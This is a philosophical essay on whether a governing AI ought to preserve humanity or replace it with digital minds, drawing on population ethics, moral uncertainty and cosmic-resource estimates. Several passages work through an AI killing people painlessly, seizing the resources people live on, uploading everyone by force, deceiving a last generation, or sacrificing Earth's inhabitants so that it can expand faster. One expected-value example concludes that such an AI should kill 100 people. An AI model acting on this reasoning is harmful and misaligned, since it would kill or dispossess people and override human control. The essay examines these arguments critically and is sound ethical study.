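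Singer tried to avoid the conclusion that it is wrong to have children by arguing that pleasure, love and knowledge have value of their own, which can make up for the desires that a new person will fail to satisfy. McMahan replies that if these goods can outweigh a new person's frustrated desires, then enough of them can also outweigh a living person's frustrated desire to go on living, so persons are replaceable after all. He adds that if no amount of them can outweigh a frustrated desire, it is wrong to have children.

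McMahan also rejects one of Singer's arguments for the claim that animals are replaceable. Parfit held that having a child who will live to 80, instead of a different child who would live to 60, matters as much as saving a 60-year-old who will then live to 80. Singer took this to show that creating a life can matter as much as continuing one. But someone is born either way in Parfit's choice between two children, whereas replacement involves creating someone when we could have created nobody. McMahan suggests a closer comparison, between saving a 20-year-old who will live to 80 and creating a person who will live to 60. Both options provide 60 years of life, yet it is hard to believe that we have as much reason to create the new person as to save the 20-year-old.

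McMahan nevertheless thinks Singer was partly right. On his view, we have some reason to create happy individuals, but a stronger reason to provide the same benefits to individuals who already have an interest in them. Animals that are not self-conscious have only weak interests in living on, so the interests of a better-off replacement can outweigh theirs. Persons have strong interests in living on, but a very large number of new persons could still outweigh one living person's interest. McMahan therefore adds a constraint against killing, which is stronger the higher the victim's moral status. He thinks this constraint is not absolute, but is strong enough that replacing a person is never permissible in practice.

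If McMahan is right, persons and animals are separated by a large difference of degree rather than a sharp line. Replacing partly self-conscious animals would be harder to justify than replacing animals that are not self-conscious at all, and an AI would need to know a lot about animal minds to tell them apart. Newborn babies would also have a weaker claim against being replaced, although McMahan discusses replacing them mainly where a serious condition would make their lives short and of poor quality.

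The difference may also protect humans less well from a governing AI than from one another. We never have to choose between one person and trillions of happier ones, so admitting that the constraint might give way in extreme conditions has little effect on how we treat one another. An AI deciding what to do with a planet could face those conditions.

Some possible beings might also have higher moral status than humans. Shulman and Bostrom call them super-patients. Some philosophers think such beings are impossible because humans already have full moral status. But if status depends on psychological capacities, as McMahan believes, it is hard to see why it should stop rising at the human level. Our interests might then count for little compared with a super-patient's, as a hen's now do compared with ours.

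### Four cases

The table shows what each ground implies for human beings in four cases.

| What the AI does | Rights | Harm of death | Person-affecting views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills everyone painlessly | Forbid it | Counts strongly against it | Count strongly against it |
| Takes resources that people live on | Forbid it if people own them or will die without them | Counts against it if people die early | Count against any loss to the living |
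| Uploads everyone by force | Forbid it | Depends on whether uploading is death | May favour it |
| Lets people freely have no children | Allow it | Has no bearing on it | Allow it |

**Painless killing.** Suppose the AI kills everyone in their sleep. Nobody feels fear or suffers, but everyone loses the rest of their life, so all three grounds count against it. Views differ more about animals. On McMahan's view, killing a hen is only slightly wrong, and a better-off replacement can outweigh that wrong. He points out that on a strictly person-affecting form of utilitarianism, no sentient being is replaceable, because a new individual's happiness is never a reason to create it. Killing the hen is therefore harder to justify on that view than on McMahan's own.

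**Removal of resources.** An AI could starve people without touching them by putting solar panels in orbit that shade their fields. A right against being killed would give people little protection if it allowed this. If the panels dimmed the sunlight only slightly, food would become more expensive but nobody would die. It is unclear whether this would violate a right, since nobody owns sunlight. A person-affecting view would count the loss, however small. The AI could also wait, as in the power supply example, and take over each home when its last occupant dies. Of the three grounds, only property rights would then give it much reason not to, and only if they include the right to leave a home to one's heirs.

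**Compulsory uploading.** If uploading is death, this case is no different from the painless killing. But suppose people have a 5% chance of surviving it and living another thousand years, and a 95% chance of dying. Someone with 40 years left could expect an average of 50 years if uploaded. If the AI cared only about how much good life each living person could expect, it would have a reason to upload everyone by force, even though it thought this would very probably kill them all. Only a right to refuse clearly rules this out. Animals cannot refuse, so an AI that cared about them would have to decide on their behalf whether to take the risk.

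**A last generation.** The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a version of voluntary childlessness in which everyone knows that humanity will die out and prefers this outcome. We can imagine that robots without feelings look after people in old age. Nobody dies early, loses property or is worse off than they would otherwise have been, so none of the three grounds gives the AI a reason to interfere.

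The claims of the living therefore do not require the species to continue. An AI could respect all of these claims and still govern an Earth without people a little over a century later, as in Shiller's planned extinction. But it would wrong living people if it secretly made them infertile or deceived them into choosing not to have children.

The same goes for animals. An AI that gave contraceptives to every deer could end the species without shortening any deer's life. Frick thinks there is a strong reason to keep humanity going, but he bases it on the value of humanity itself, not on anyone's claims.

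### Future people and climate change

Strict person-affecting views have trouble accounting for harm to people who do not exist yet. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* describes a carbon policy that would be slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people now alive but would mean much better lives for the trillions who will live two centuries from now and later. As in Shiller's climate example, the policy would also change who is born, so it would not make any of those trillions better off than they would otherwise have been. On a strict view, only the small loss to people now alive counts, so the policy should be rejected. An AI with this view would have no reason, apart from our own wishes, to leave our distant descendants a pleasant planet.

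Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, proposes a view between strict person-affecting views and the total view, and argues that it can handle such cases. Any solution has to imply that if some people or other are going to live in the future, we have reason to prefer that they be people with better lives. But this could support the case for replacement. An AI deciding who should live after the present generation would have reason to choose digital minds over human children if the digital minds would have better lives.

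McMahan's distinction would limit this argument, because a reason to prefer one happier successor to one less happy one is not automatically a reason to prefer 120 digital minds to a single human. But replacing humans one for one would still end the species.

### Once digital minds exist

Person-affecting views also count the interests of digital minds once they exist. So even if an AI may not take resources from humans for the sake of minds it could create, it might use spare resources to create those minds and then find that their needs outweigh ours.

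The AI may have a duty not to harm existing people by creating new minds, but Shulman and Bostrom think this duty would presumably not apply if the harm fell on a later generation, because the AI's choice would also affect which humans were born. For example, the AI could create minds whose demands would become a problem only in two hundred years, without making any particular human worse off.

Digital minds may also come to have stronger claims because of how much death would harm them. Shulman and Bostrom expect there may be economic pressure to delete outdated minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. The deleted minds could be psychologically mature and capable of living for a very long time, yet die young. If dying young is especially bad for someone who could have lived much longer, these minds would have an especially strong claim to resources that extended their lives.

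Rights give humans and animals already alive a stronger claim, because a newcomer's need does not usually entitle it to someone else's home. But rights would also protect existing digital minds, so the AI could not delete one to save electricity, just as it could not kill a human to save food. Shulman and Bostrom also warn against simply giving humans a special status, since people have used similar positions to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals.

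### What to do under moral uncertainty

A governing AI might have to act without knowing which view of population ethics is correct, since nobody knows. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord examine treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. The AI would evaluate each option under each theory, weight the results by its confidence in the theories, and choose the option with the highest expected value.

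They show that when enough lives are at stake, this method tends to favour whatever the total view recommends, even if the AI thinks the total view is probably false. In the example of the 100 people and their power supply, suppose the AI is 99% confident that only the 100 count and 1% confident in the total view, and that a year of life for one of the 100 has the same value on both. Switching the supply to digital minds at once has an expected value of 9,600 units, compared with 8,800 for waiting until the 100 have died. On this method, the AI should therefore switch at once and kill the 100 people, even though it is 99% sure that the total view is wrong.

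Greaves and Ord sympathise somewhat with readers who reject the method because of such results. But the obvious alternative, acting only on the theory one finds most likely, also has serious problems. An AI choosing among many theories might have only 10% confidence in the most likely one, yet follow it even when it was 90% sure that another option was much better.

The result is also less threatening than it looks, because it concerns only which outcomes are better. Greaves and Ord leave open whether an agent should always bring about the best outcome or only within certain constraints. An AI could rank outcomes according to the total view and still be under a constraint not to kill anyone.

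Shulman and Bostrom think that uncertainty more plausibly supports setting aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if giving everything to super-beneficiaries would probably be better. An AI could do this by dividing resources between moral theories in proportion to its confidence in them. If the power supply were a thousand times larger and the AI had only 1% confidence in a person-affecting view, that view's share would support 1,000 people, ten times as many as there are. With the original supply, a 1% share would keep only one of the 100 people alive.

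## Is there reason to keep humankind going beyond the interests of living people?

If everyone freely stopped having children, humankind would die out even if a governing AI respected every claim of the people now alive. Anyone who thinks the AI should try to prevent this must believe that humankind matters for some reason beyond those claims. Philosophers have defended several versions of that belief, and all of them face the charge of speciesism. If we may prefer humans because they are our own kind, a racist can defend preferring his own race in the same way. It is also unclear why an AI, which is not human, should share the preference.

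### Going extinct and being extinct

In the 2025 article on extinction caused by superintelligence, Torres distinguishes the process of Going Extinct from the state of Being Extinct and uses the distinction to sort views into three groups. People with equivalence views object only to the process, while those with further-loss views also object to the state. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if there were no humans, because our lives contain so much misery or because we do so much harm to other species, but most of them still oppose killing anyone.

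Suppose a catastrophe kills everyone over a week. Nearly everyone agrees that it gets worse as more people die. Equivalence theorists think the last death is as bad as any other, but further-loss theorists such as Parfit think it is far worse, because everything that could have come later is lost with it.

Equivalence theorists can still regard extinction as horrific. Torres points out that people in a disaster often comfort each other by saying that it is not the end of the world. A generation that knew humanity was ending would not have that comfort.

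Further-loss views give us strong reasons to fear an empty future, but weaker reasons to want humans in it, because digital minds could make up for many of the losses. The first five losses in the table come from Torres's survey of the literature. The table's answers assume that the digital minds are conscious.

| What would be lost if nobody were left | Could digital minds preserve it? |
|---|---|
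| The well-being of future generations | Yes, and they might increase it |
| Unfinished projects, such as a complete theory of the universe | Yes, probably sooner than we could |
| Moral agents, perhaps the only ones in the universe | Yes, if they can act for moral reasons |
| Art, science and philosophy | Mostly, if they care about them |
| The memory of people who have died | Yes |
| Human beings themselves | No |

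So a further-loss theorist could welcome replacement. To object, we need a reason to care about the last row even when the others have been addressed.

### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Suppose a town could melt down its medieval bell and cast a slightly better one. If only the amount of value matters, the town should do it. But Cohen thinks we can also value the bell as the particular thing it is, or because of our relation to it, as a woman might value the bell that rang at her wedding. He adds briefly that we must accept some things as given, instead of shaping everything to our wishes.

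On this view, humankind is a valuable thing that already exists, so the fact that digital minds would have better lives than humans does not settle whether they should replace us. Humankind can also outlast all its present members, as a choir does by recruiting new singers. The view's implications are less clear if people stop having children. An AI that let humankind end this way would not have destroyed anything, but if it valued humankind, it would presumably regret the loss and might encourage people to change their minds.

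Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* notes that the bias is not absolute. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen asking readers not to expect him to say how much it should count against other considerations. A town may be right to keep its bell when the new one would be slightly better, but not when selling the metal would save a thousand lives. In the energy example, digital minds get 120 times as many years of life from the same resources, and Cohen gives us no way to tell whether that gain is large enough to justify replacing humans.

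Sass (2021) argues in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can explain many such cases without a special bias. An old bell may be more valuable than a new one because of its historical significance. An AI that accepted this would include our history in its calculations, but it would weigh that history against everything else, and a digital civilisation that lasted long enough would have a longer history than ours.

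Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason to conserve on people's attachments. We become attached to things that are part of our lives, and losing them hurts, so we have a reason to favour something that someone is attached to over something that no one is. This view is more modest than Cohen's and easier to accept. However, it protects humankind only as long as someone is attached to it, so it still depends on the interests of living people.

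Cohen's version holds up fairly well against the charge of speciesism. It would protect gorillas as well as humans, and digital minds too once they existed. It also doesn't rank races, because it treats every existing people as worth keeping. But someone could use it to defend keeping newcomers out of a town so that its population stays the same. Justice must therefore override the bias at some point, and Cohen, who remained a socialist, would surely have agreed.

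This argument could also apply to an AI. A French visitor has a reason not to burn down a Japanese temple even if she feels no connection to it. If humankind is valuable in the same way, an AI has a reason not to destroy us. Accepting some things as given may be even more important for a governing AI than for us, because it could remake almost anything.

### What we value and who comes after us

Danaher's case for artificial offspring relies on Samuel Scheffler's idea that much of the meaning in our lives depends on others living after us. Scheffler tests this idea with P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early in this scenario, but Scheffler expects that many people would lose interest in much of what they do.

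This point concerns the interests of living people, but it gives an AI more reason to keep the species going than rights or the harm of death do. The last generation would suffer the loss, so an AI trying to spare people from it would have to make sure there was always another generation, unless one really preferred to be the last. Danaher's artificial offspring would also prevent the loss if people cared about them enough.

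An AI might falsely tell the last generation that humans were thriving on a planet around another star. The lie might prevent despair but not the loss, because whether a cancer researcher's work ever helps anyone depends on what happens after her death, whatever she believes about it.

Scheffler has a second argument, which does not depend on anyone's interests. He thinks valuing something is closely connected to wanting it to last. We value singing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes, and part of what shocks us about extinction is that all of these would disappear at once. This need not involve any prejudice, since someone can want Yiddish songs to survive without thinking that Yiddish speakers matter more than other people.

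An AI that had learned to value our songs would have its own reason to want them to survive. But it might be satisfied with digital minds that loved the songs and sang them well. Scheffler's second argument therefore supports preserving human culture more strongly than it supports preserving humans.

### Preferring our own kind

Bernard Williams gives his fullest defence of partiality in "The Human Prejudice". He imagines wise and benevolent aliens who come to Earth and conclude that things will never go well in this part of the universe until humans are gone. If the aliens were right, a strictly impartial person would apparently have to help them. Williams thinks the proper response to such a person is to ask which side they are on.

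Williams denies that this is like racism. Racists rarely offer someone's race as a complete reason for treating them badly, and usually add false claims about intelligence or character, but people do accept "she's a human being" as a reason to help someone. This is not a very good reply, because some racists openly give race as their whole reason, and people can widely accept a bad reason. A slave owner could also have asked a neighbour who helped people escape, "Which side are you on?"

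Scott Alexander's blog essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) has a similar example, in which an alien fleet is coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. Alexander expects that even Larry Page, who accused Musk of speciesism, would side with the humans. He then asks whether it would be racist for a Native American not to want English colonists to wipe out Native Americans. It obviously would not, because she wants her people to survive, whereas the slave owner wants his people to keep their power over others. By the same standard, humans can resist being wiped out without being speciesist, but they cannot appeal to loyalty to justify mistreating digital minds or animals.

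Alexander explains his example by saying that the aliens would violate basic rights to life, liberty and property. If this is the whole explanation, the example gives us no reason to keep humankind going beyond the claims of living people. To test whether we have a further reason to prefer humans, we should imagine peaceful aliens who would settle on Earth only if we chose to die out, and whose lives would be better than those of our descendants. Anyone who still sees a reason to have human children must be relying on something other than rights.

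The AI researcher Nina Panickssery likens the reason for preserving humankind to love for one's family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she sees no more reason to accept such a replacement of humankind. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a general theory of value on which only biological humans count, but she defends a preference for her own kind, which she describes as hardwired by biology.

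The appeal to biology does not help much, since a racist could make it too, and we rightly resist some natural urges, such as the urge to hurt people who oppose us. The comparison with families is better, but we love our relatives partly because we have shared our lives with them, and most humans are strangers to us. Favoring strangers because they are human looks more like racial loyalty than like love for a sister.

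Panickssery could reply that if humankind ended, every family would end with it. Many people who want humankind to continue are thinking at least partly of their own grandchildren. If enough people want grandchildren and get them, the species will continue even if nobody prefers humans as such. This version of the argument seems much less open to the charge of speciesism, though it depends on people continuing to want families.

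### Reasons for people and reasons for an AI

Even if it is acceptable for humans to prefer their own kind, it doesn't follow that an AI should. Panickssery accepts the corresponding point about families. She prefers her own family to yours, but it would be odd for her to say that you should prefer hers too. Her argument gives people a reason to build an AI that favours humans, but it leaves open whether the AI would have its own reason to keep favouring them.

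An AI might have a reason to keep humankind going because of its role. Parents can appoint a guardian who is not related to their children, and once she accepts, she has a duty to put the children first. An AI that had agreed to look after humans might have the same kind of duty. It is debatable, though, whether an AI can agree to anything if its makers decided what it would want.

A related question is whether partiality that somebody trained into an AI could be a real reason. Human partiality has causes too. A commenter on *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* says that we care about our biological descendants because our instincts and cultures have programmed us to. If a parent's love can be a reason even though it came from evolution, an AI's concern for humans could be a reason even though it came from training. But people sometimes reject their instincts after thinking about them, and an AI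 could do the same with its concern for us.

A different objection is that nobody should give this much power to an AI that favours humans. We let parents favour their children, but we do not let judges favour theirs, because everyone else depends on the judge being fair. A governing AI would be more like a judge than a parent, and there would be no higher court to appeal to. Defenders of partiality can point out that most people accept governments putting their own citizens first. But most people also think a government should not kill or rob foreigners to benefit its citizens, so the comparison supports only a limited preference for humans.

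An impartial AI could also protect humankind without preferring us. It could recognise that people care about their own families and leave them the means to have children, just as a court can respect a mother's love for her son without sharing it. It would have to do the same for digital minds with families or communities. This seems the best way to give an AI a reason to act on Panickssery's preference. But how much room the AI left us would depend on how many others had similar claims.

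### How human would a successor need to be?

Some people would accept a successor to humankind if it were enough like us. Alexander describes two futures to show what he would want. In one, AIs and cyborgs colonise the galaxy, argue about politics, build monuments and remember humans fondly. Humans may stay on Earth, or they may die out because they prefer robots to real relationships. In the other, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips.

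One difference he looks for between these futures is consciousness, which he thinks might not come automatically with intelligence. He would also be more comfortable with distinct individuals than with something like a hive mind. He hopes for art, philosophy and curiosity too. Any AI would need some physics to achieve its goals, but it might have no use for music, which he suspects is a side effect of how human brains happen to work.

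Alexander also doesn't expect us to keep a place in the future by merging with AI. For about ten years after a computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of human grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. He would worry about a successor that took over by force, even if it met all his other conditions.

*Eigenism* (2026) puts more weight on individuality. It considers a version of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion in which we give up human civilisation for a hundred trillion barely happy AIs, whose total happiness would be greater. It responds with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides what a group achieves among its members according to what each adds. Suppose any one of a thousand identical AIs could do a job worth 1,000 units and the other copies would add nothing. The formula gives each copy one unit, and the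 total stays at 1,000 however many copies we make.

This is a good reason not to replace humans with interchangeable copies, and it treats humans and AIs alike. But it would not protect us from being replaced by a varied population of digital minds, each with something unusual to offer. It could also give little weight to a human whose talents were common, which is a strange result for a theory meant to protect people from replacement.

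A successor could meet all of these conditions and still want things that we would hate. Carlsmith (2024) raises this problem in *An even deeper atheism* by asking "Who isn't a paperclipper?" Many people who worry about AI think that even a small error in the values of a sufficiently powerful AI could ruin the future. But humans also disagree about values. If small differences are so dangerous, a neighbour with the power to reshape everything might also create a universe that seemed worthless to you.

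So a human successor would not guarantee a good future, and we cannot reject an AI merely because its values differ from ours as much as our neighbours' do. The essay also discusses a complaint by the economist Robin Hanson that people who worry about AI treat AIs as alien and want too much control over the values of the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this complaint implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort. Preserving humankind is easier to defend against Hanson's complaint if the aim is for humans to have a place in the future, not for human values to control all of it.

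Panickssery judges a successor to humankind by how it comes about. She would accept very gradual change if each generation came from the one before and approved of the next, just as she accepts our evolution from earlier apes. She would object if those apes had raised llamas for meat and the llamas had become clever and kind, peacefully sterilised the apes and taken over. But she might accept descendants who had evolved in a faithful computer simulation of her uploaded family, so her objection is not really to silicon. An AI that followed her view would let people change themselves into something quite unlike us, but would not let a better species replace them.

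### What surveys show about extinction

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people share Parfit's view that extinction is far worse than a disaster that leaves survivors. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. They then asked larger groups to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone.

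Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater. Those who saw a bigger gap between 80% and 100% than between no catastrophe and 80% counted as finding extinction uniquely bad. Other groups considered versions in which the victims were zebras, or in which the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. Another group was reminded to think about the long-term consequences, and another was told that humanity would have a very long and happy future if it survived. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

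| Participants | Standard version | Zebras | Sterility | Long-term reminder | Happy future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,251 British people | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| 855 Americans | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| 196 Oxford students | 37% | not asked | not asked | not asked | 77% |
| 71 people who put reducing existential risk first | 86% | not asked | not asked | not asked | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people in the standard version think mostly about the victims, and that more people notice what losing the whole species would mean when the victims are zebras or when, as in the sterility version, nobody dies. The sterility result is less certain than the others because its difference from the standard version was not statistically significant in the American sample. Even in the sterility version, which is the closest to a planned extinction, most people in both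 countries did not find extinction uniquely bad.

The experiment leaves out some relevant people. In the standard version, about a third of the Oxford students did not give the expected ranking, so they never got the second question. Some of them may have thought that an Earth without humans would be better than one with a few survivors.

The happy-future version is the most interesting for the question of replacement. It made people much more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that many of them care about how good the future would be. But they were comparing a happy human future with one in which human knowledge and culture were gone forever, so their answers do not show whether they would have minded losing humans if happy digital minds had kept that knowledge and culture.

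More recent surveys also leave this open. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked small online samples in the United States and China whether extinction within a century would be good, bad or neither. In each sample, 66% to 70% said bad, 7% to 9% said good, and the rest said neither. One of the most common reasons for calling it bad was that all human progress would be lost, which might not happen if AIs took over from us. Most participants also imagined a disaster with a great deal of suffering, although on average they still thought a painless extinction would be bad.

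Surveys about AI get closer to the subject but ask other questions. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that in 2023, 63% of American adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported one on sentient AI. People could support such bans because they fear for their jobs or their lives, or because they do not want AIs to suffer. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) asks whether it would be wrong to exploit robots or let them die, including robots built to work in radioactive mines. Someone could answer yes and still want humans to continue. A more direct experiment would describe the same happy future twice, once with human inhabitants and once with digital ones, and ask how bad it would be to lose each.

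Even a clear majority against replacement would not show that replacement was wrong. Across the six studies in *Humans First*, which had 2,217 participants, most people put humans before animals even when the animals had equal or greater mental abilities. Critics of speciesism would call this the prejudice they object to. Surveys are more useful to an AI that already accepts that people's wishes matter, since it can use them to learn what people want. But it should be careful with the answers, because a brief reminder about the long-term future roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad.

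## How much value would be lost by protecting them?

If there is a reason to keep humans and other animals, we can still ask whether it justifies the value lost by protecting them. The fractional loss is the share of attainable value that an AI would give up, and the absolute loss is the amount. When a flood kills a hundred people in a city of ten million, the fractional loss is one in 100,000 and the absolute loss is a hundred lives. Protecting humans and other animals could involve a tiny fractional loss but a huge absolute one, and much of the dispute is about which matters.

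### Earth's share of the sunlight

Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors to power digital minds but wants to leave Earth its usual daylight. By the time sunlight reaches us, it has spread over a sphere with a radius of about 149.6 million kilometres. Earth blocks a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres. Its share of the light is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

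πR² / 4πd² = (6,371 / 149,600,000)² / 4 ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

This is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The true loss would be somewhat higher, because the AI would also have to keep the collectors' waste heat away from Earth. If the collectors could not move aside as Earth passed, the AI would have to leave a gap along the whole orbit and lose at least 4 parts in 100,000.

Earth matters more as a source of building material. It has only about 1/450 of the total mass of the planets, most of which is in Jupiter, but about half the mass of the four rocky ones. An AI that needed a lot of rock and metal quickly would therefore lose more by sparing Earth than one that needed only energy.

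The absolute loss is large even if we count only the sunlight that reaches Earth. Bostrom has estimated that computers powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^17 or fewer. On those figures, the sunlight that reaches Earth could power 4.5 × 10^15 minds like ours at once, more than 500,000 for every person now alive.

### A galaxy for humans and animals

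An AI that left the solar system could draw on the cosmic endowment, all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Bostrom considers what would happen if such an AI discovered that the right act is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. It might turn the whole endowment into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. We would probably all die, because running human brains is a less efficient way to do that.

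Bostrom would prefer a compromise that permanently sets aside a share of resources for humans and animals. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Haggstrom, 2014), he suggests reserving the Milky Way. Humans and other animals could flourish in this galaxy for billions of years, while a hundred billion others would still become hedonium.

The fractional loss would then be about one part in a hundred billion. More recently, MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, estimates that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, containing about 10^22 stars in total. This raises the Milky Way's share to one part in 20 billion, which is still smaller than the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. If other civilisations had already taken 99.9% of those galaxies, the Milky Way's share of what was left would still be only one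 part in 20 million.

### One part in ten thousand

Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01%. The table shows each policy's result as a percentage of the best result on each standard. The entry for humans on the total view uses the energy ratio of 120 to 1 from the earlier example.

| Policy | On the total view | By ordinary human standards |
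|---|---|---|
| A: everything to humans | Under 1% | 100% |
| B: everything to super-beneficiaries | 100% | 0% |
| C: 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | About 99.99% | Perhaps 90% or more |

Policy C does well on the total view because 0.01% of the resources produces at most 0.01% of the value. It also does well by human standards, because most of what we want for ourselves matters less and less as we get more of it. A person with a million times today's average income would therefore not be much worse off than one with ten billion times as much.

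We can check the figure of 90% by supposing that every tenfold increase in energy improves our lives by the same amount. Humans now use about 2 × 10^13 watts. The stars in the endowment would supply about 4 × 10^48 watts if they were all like the Sun, which is roughly 35 tenfold increases over what we use now. Under policy C we would miss the last four, so we would get 31 of the 35, or about 89% of the possible improvement.

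This works only if the AI goes into space. If it stayed on Earth, nearly everyone would die under policy C, because 0.01% of Earth's surface is about the size of Costa Rica. If everyone now alive had to live there, each person would have about six square metres, with nothing left for animals. But 0.01% of 20 billion galaxies is two million.

It also works only for people whose wants can be fully satisfied. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or might want to own galaxies as collector's items. Someone who simply wanted humans to own as many galaxies as possible would find policy C only 0.01% as good as policy A.

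### What delay would cost

An AI that protected humans might also start later. It might wait for the last people to die, or build its first spacecraft without the metal under their cities. Bostrom has estimated how many digital lives we lose by waiting to use the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours:

1. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars. At 10^42 operations a second for each, they could power 10^55 operations a second.
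2. Simulating one human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second, so the stars could run 10^38 minds at once.
3. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay costs 10^38 lives.
4. There are about 3 × 10^9 seconds in a century, so each second of delay costs about 3 × 10^28 lives, which Bostrom gives as about 10^29.

If we count only biological humans, with ten billion around each star, each second still costs more than ten trillion lives.

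Despite these numbers, Bostrom concludes that haste matters less than reducing existential risk, which is the risk of extinction or anything else that would permanently ruin our prospects. Since galaxies last for billions of years, he reckons that reducing this risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. If ten million years is at most 1% of the time available, that time is at least a billion years, so a century's delay would use up at most about one ten-millionth of it.

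The size of the endowment has little effect on this fraction. Counting all 10^22 stars multiplies both the lives lost per second of delay and the total number of lives by a billion, relative to Bostrom's estimate.

We can use the same billion years to compare delays with reserves. For each reserve, the next table gives the share of the endowment that would be lost, based on the newer estimate of the endowment's size, and the delay that would lose the same share.

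| What the AI sets aside | Share of the endowment | Delay with the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10^-32 | About a millionth of a billionth of a second |
| All the Sun's output | 10^-22 | 3 millionths of a second |
| The Milky Way | 5 × 10^-11 | 18 days |
| 0.01% of everything | 10^-4 | 100,000 years |

On the total view, then, an AI would lose less value by giving humans the Milky Way for ever than by waiting three weeks to leave the solar system. If it waited a century for a planned extinction like Shiller's, it would lose about 2,000 times as much value as it would by reserving the Milky Way. But it would not have to wait, because it could send probes to other stars while people lived out their lives on Earth.

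The comparison assumes that the AI should use energy as soon as it can. It might be better to store energy until the universe has cooled, because colder computers can do more with the same energy, though MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the details are disputed. An AI that planned to wait would still have a reason to reach other stars early, because they burn whether or not anyone uses their light, and the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach.

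### Haggstrom's objection

Bostrom defends the Milky Way reserve partly by arguing that it would lose only a very small fraction of the total value. He accepts that choosing it means not putting moral permissibility above everything else, but thinks the choice is "consistent with placing great weight on morality".

Haggstrom disagrees. He imagines Bostrom finishing the AI's program and choosing between a universe made entirely of hedonium and one in which the Milky Way is a reserve. Every other galaxy becomes hedonium either way, so the choice should depend only on what happens in the Milky Way. Bostrom might be choosing 10^24 thriving beings there over 10^45 even happier ones, forgoing 10^21 happier beings for each one in the reserve. Haggstrom thinks that if the utilitarian theory is true, choosing the reserve would be many orders of magnitude worse than any other immoral act ever carried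 out on Earth.

He compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. One death among seven billion people is a loss of about 1.4 parts in ten billion, more than ten times the fraction lost when one galaxy in a hundred billion is given up. If the small size of the fraction were enough to make the reserve acceptable, it would also make murder acceptable.

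On a person-affecting view, the cases differ because a murder victim exists, while the 10^45 beings never will if the AI keeps the reserve. But Bostrom cannot rely on this difference, because he assumes in his example that possible pleasures count.

Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve but does not know what he would do if he had to choose. He denies only that someone who chose the reserve would be giving great weight to morality. His reasoning also applies to smaller reserves. An AI that spares Earth gives up the 4.5 × 10^15 minds that Earth's sunlight could power, whatever it does with other stars.

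### Could a well-aligned AI sacrifice the living?

The same calculation could lead an AI to endanger living people even if it had values that many of us would endorse, so Haggstrom's example can't be dismissed just because an AI that makes hedonium seems badly designed. Suppose we ask an AI to create as many flourishing lives as the universe can support. At first, all the mines, factories and power stations it needs are on Earth, and people depend on them. If taking them would let it start settling space sooner, it might conclude that it should take them.

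Sacrificing humans and other sentient animals would bring an astronomical gain as well as an astronomical loss. If each second of delay loses 10^29 lives, a delay of 10^-19 seconds loses ten billion, more than the number of people now alive. By this reasoning, the AI could not justify even pausing to ask whether anyone would agree to be uploaded.

An AI that reasoned like this might still let humans and other animals flourish, even if it would sacrifice Earth for the galaxy, then the galaxy for its neighbours, and so on. The endowment is finite, so the sacrifices would have to end, and they might be so far apart that whole civilisations could flourish in between.

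A more promising argument is that the AI would probably gain little by taking Earth. It would need only enough material for the first probes, which could then build others from asteroids and uninhabited planets. The AI could probably spread at close to its maximum speed while leaving most of Earth alone. That would greatly reduce the conflict, but an AI that cared only about total value would still take anything on Earth that let it spread even a second sooner.

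Haste would also leave no time to study consciousness before replacing anyone, and the power supply example showed that a far-sighted AI has good reason to study it first. By Bostrom's comparison, delaying a century to be careful is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good long-run future by more than about one in ten million.

Caution would protect humans and animals only while the AI could still learn something by waiting. Similar caution could also lead an AI to remove humans if it saw a one-in-a-million chance that they would sabotage its plans.

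### Does value rise in step with resources?

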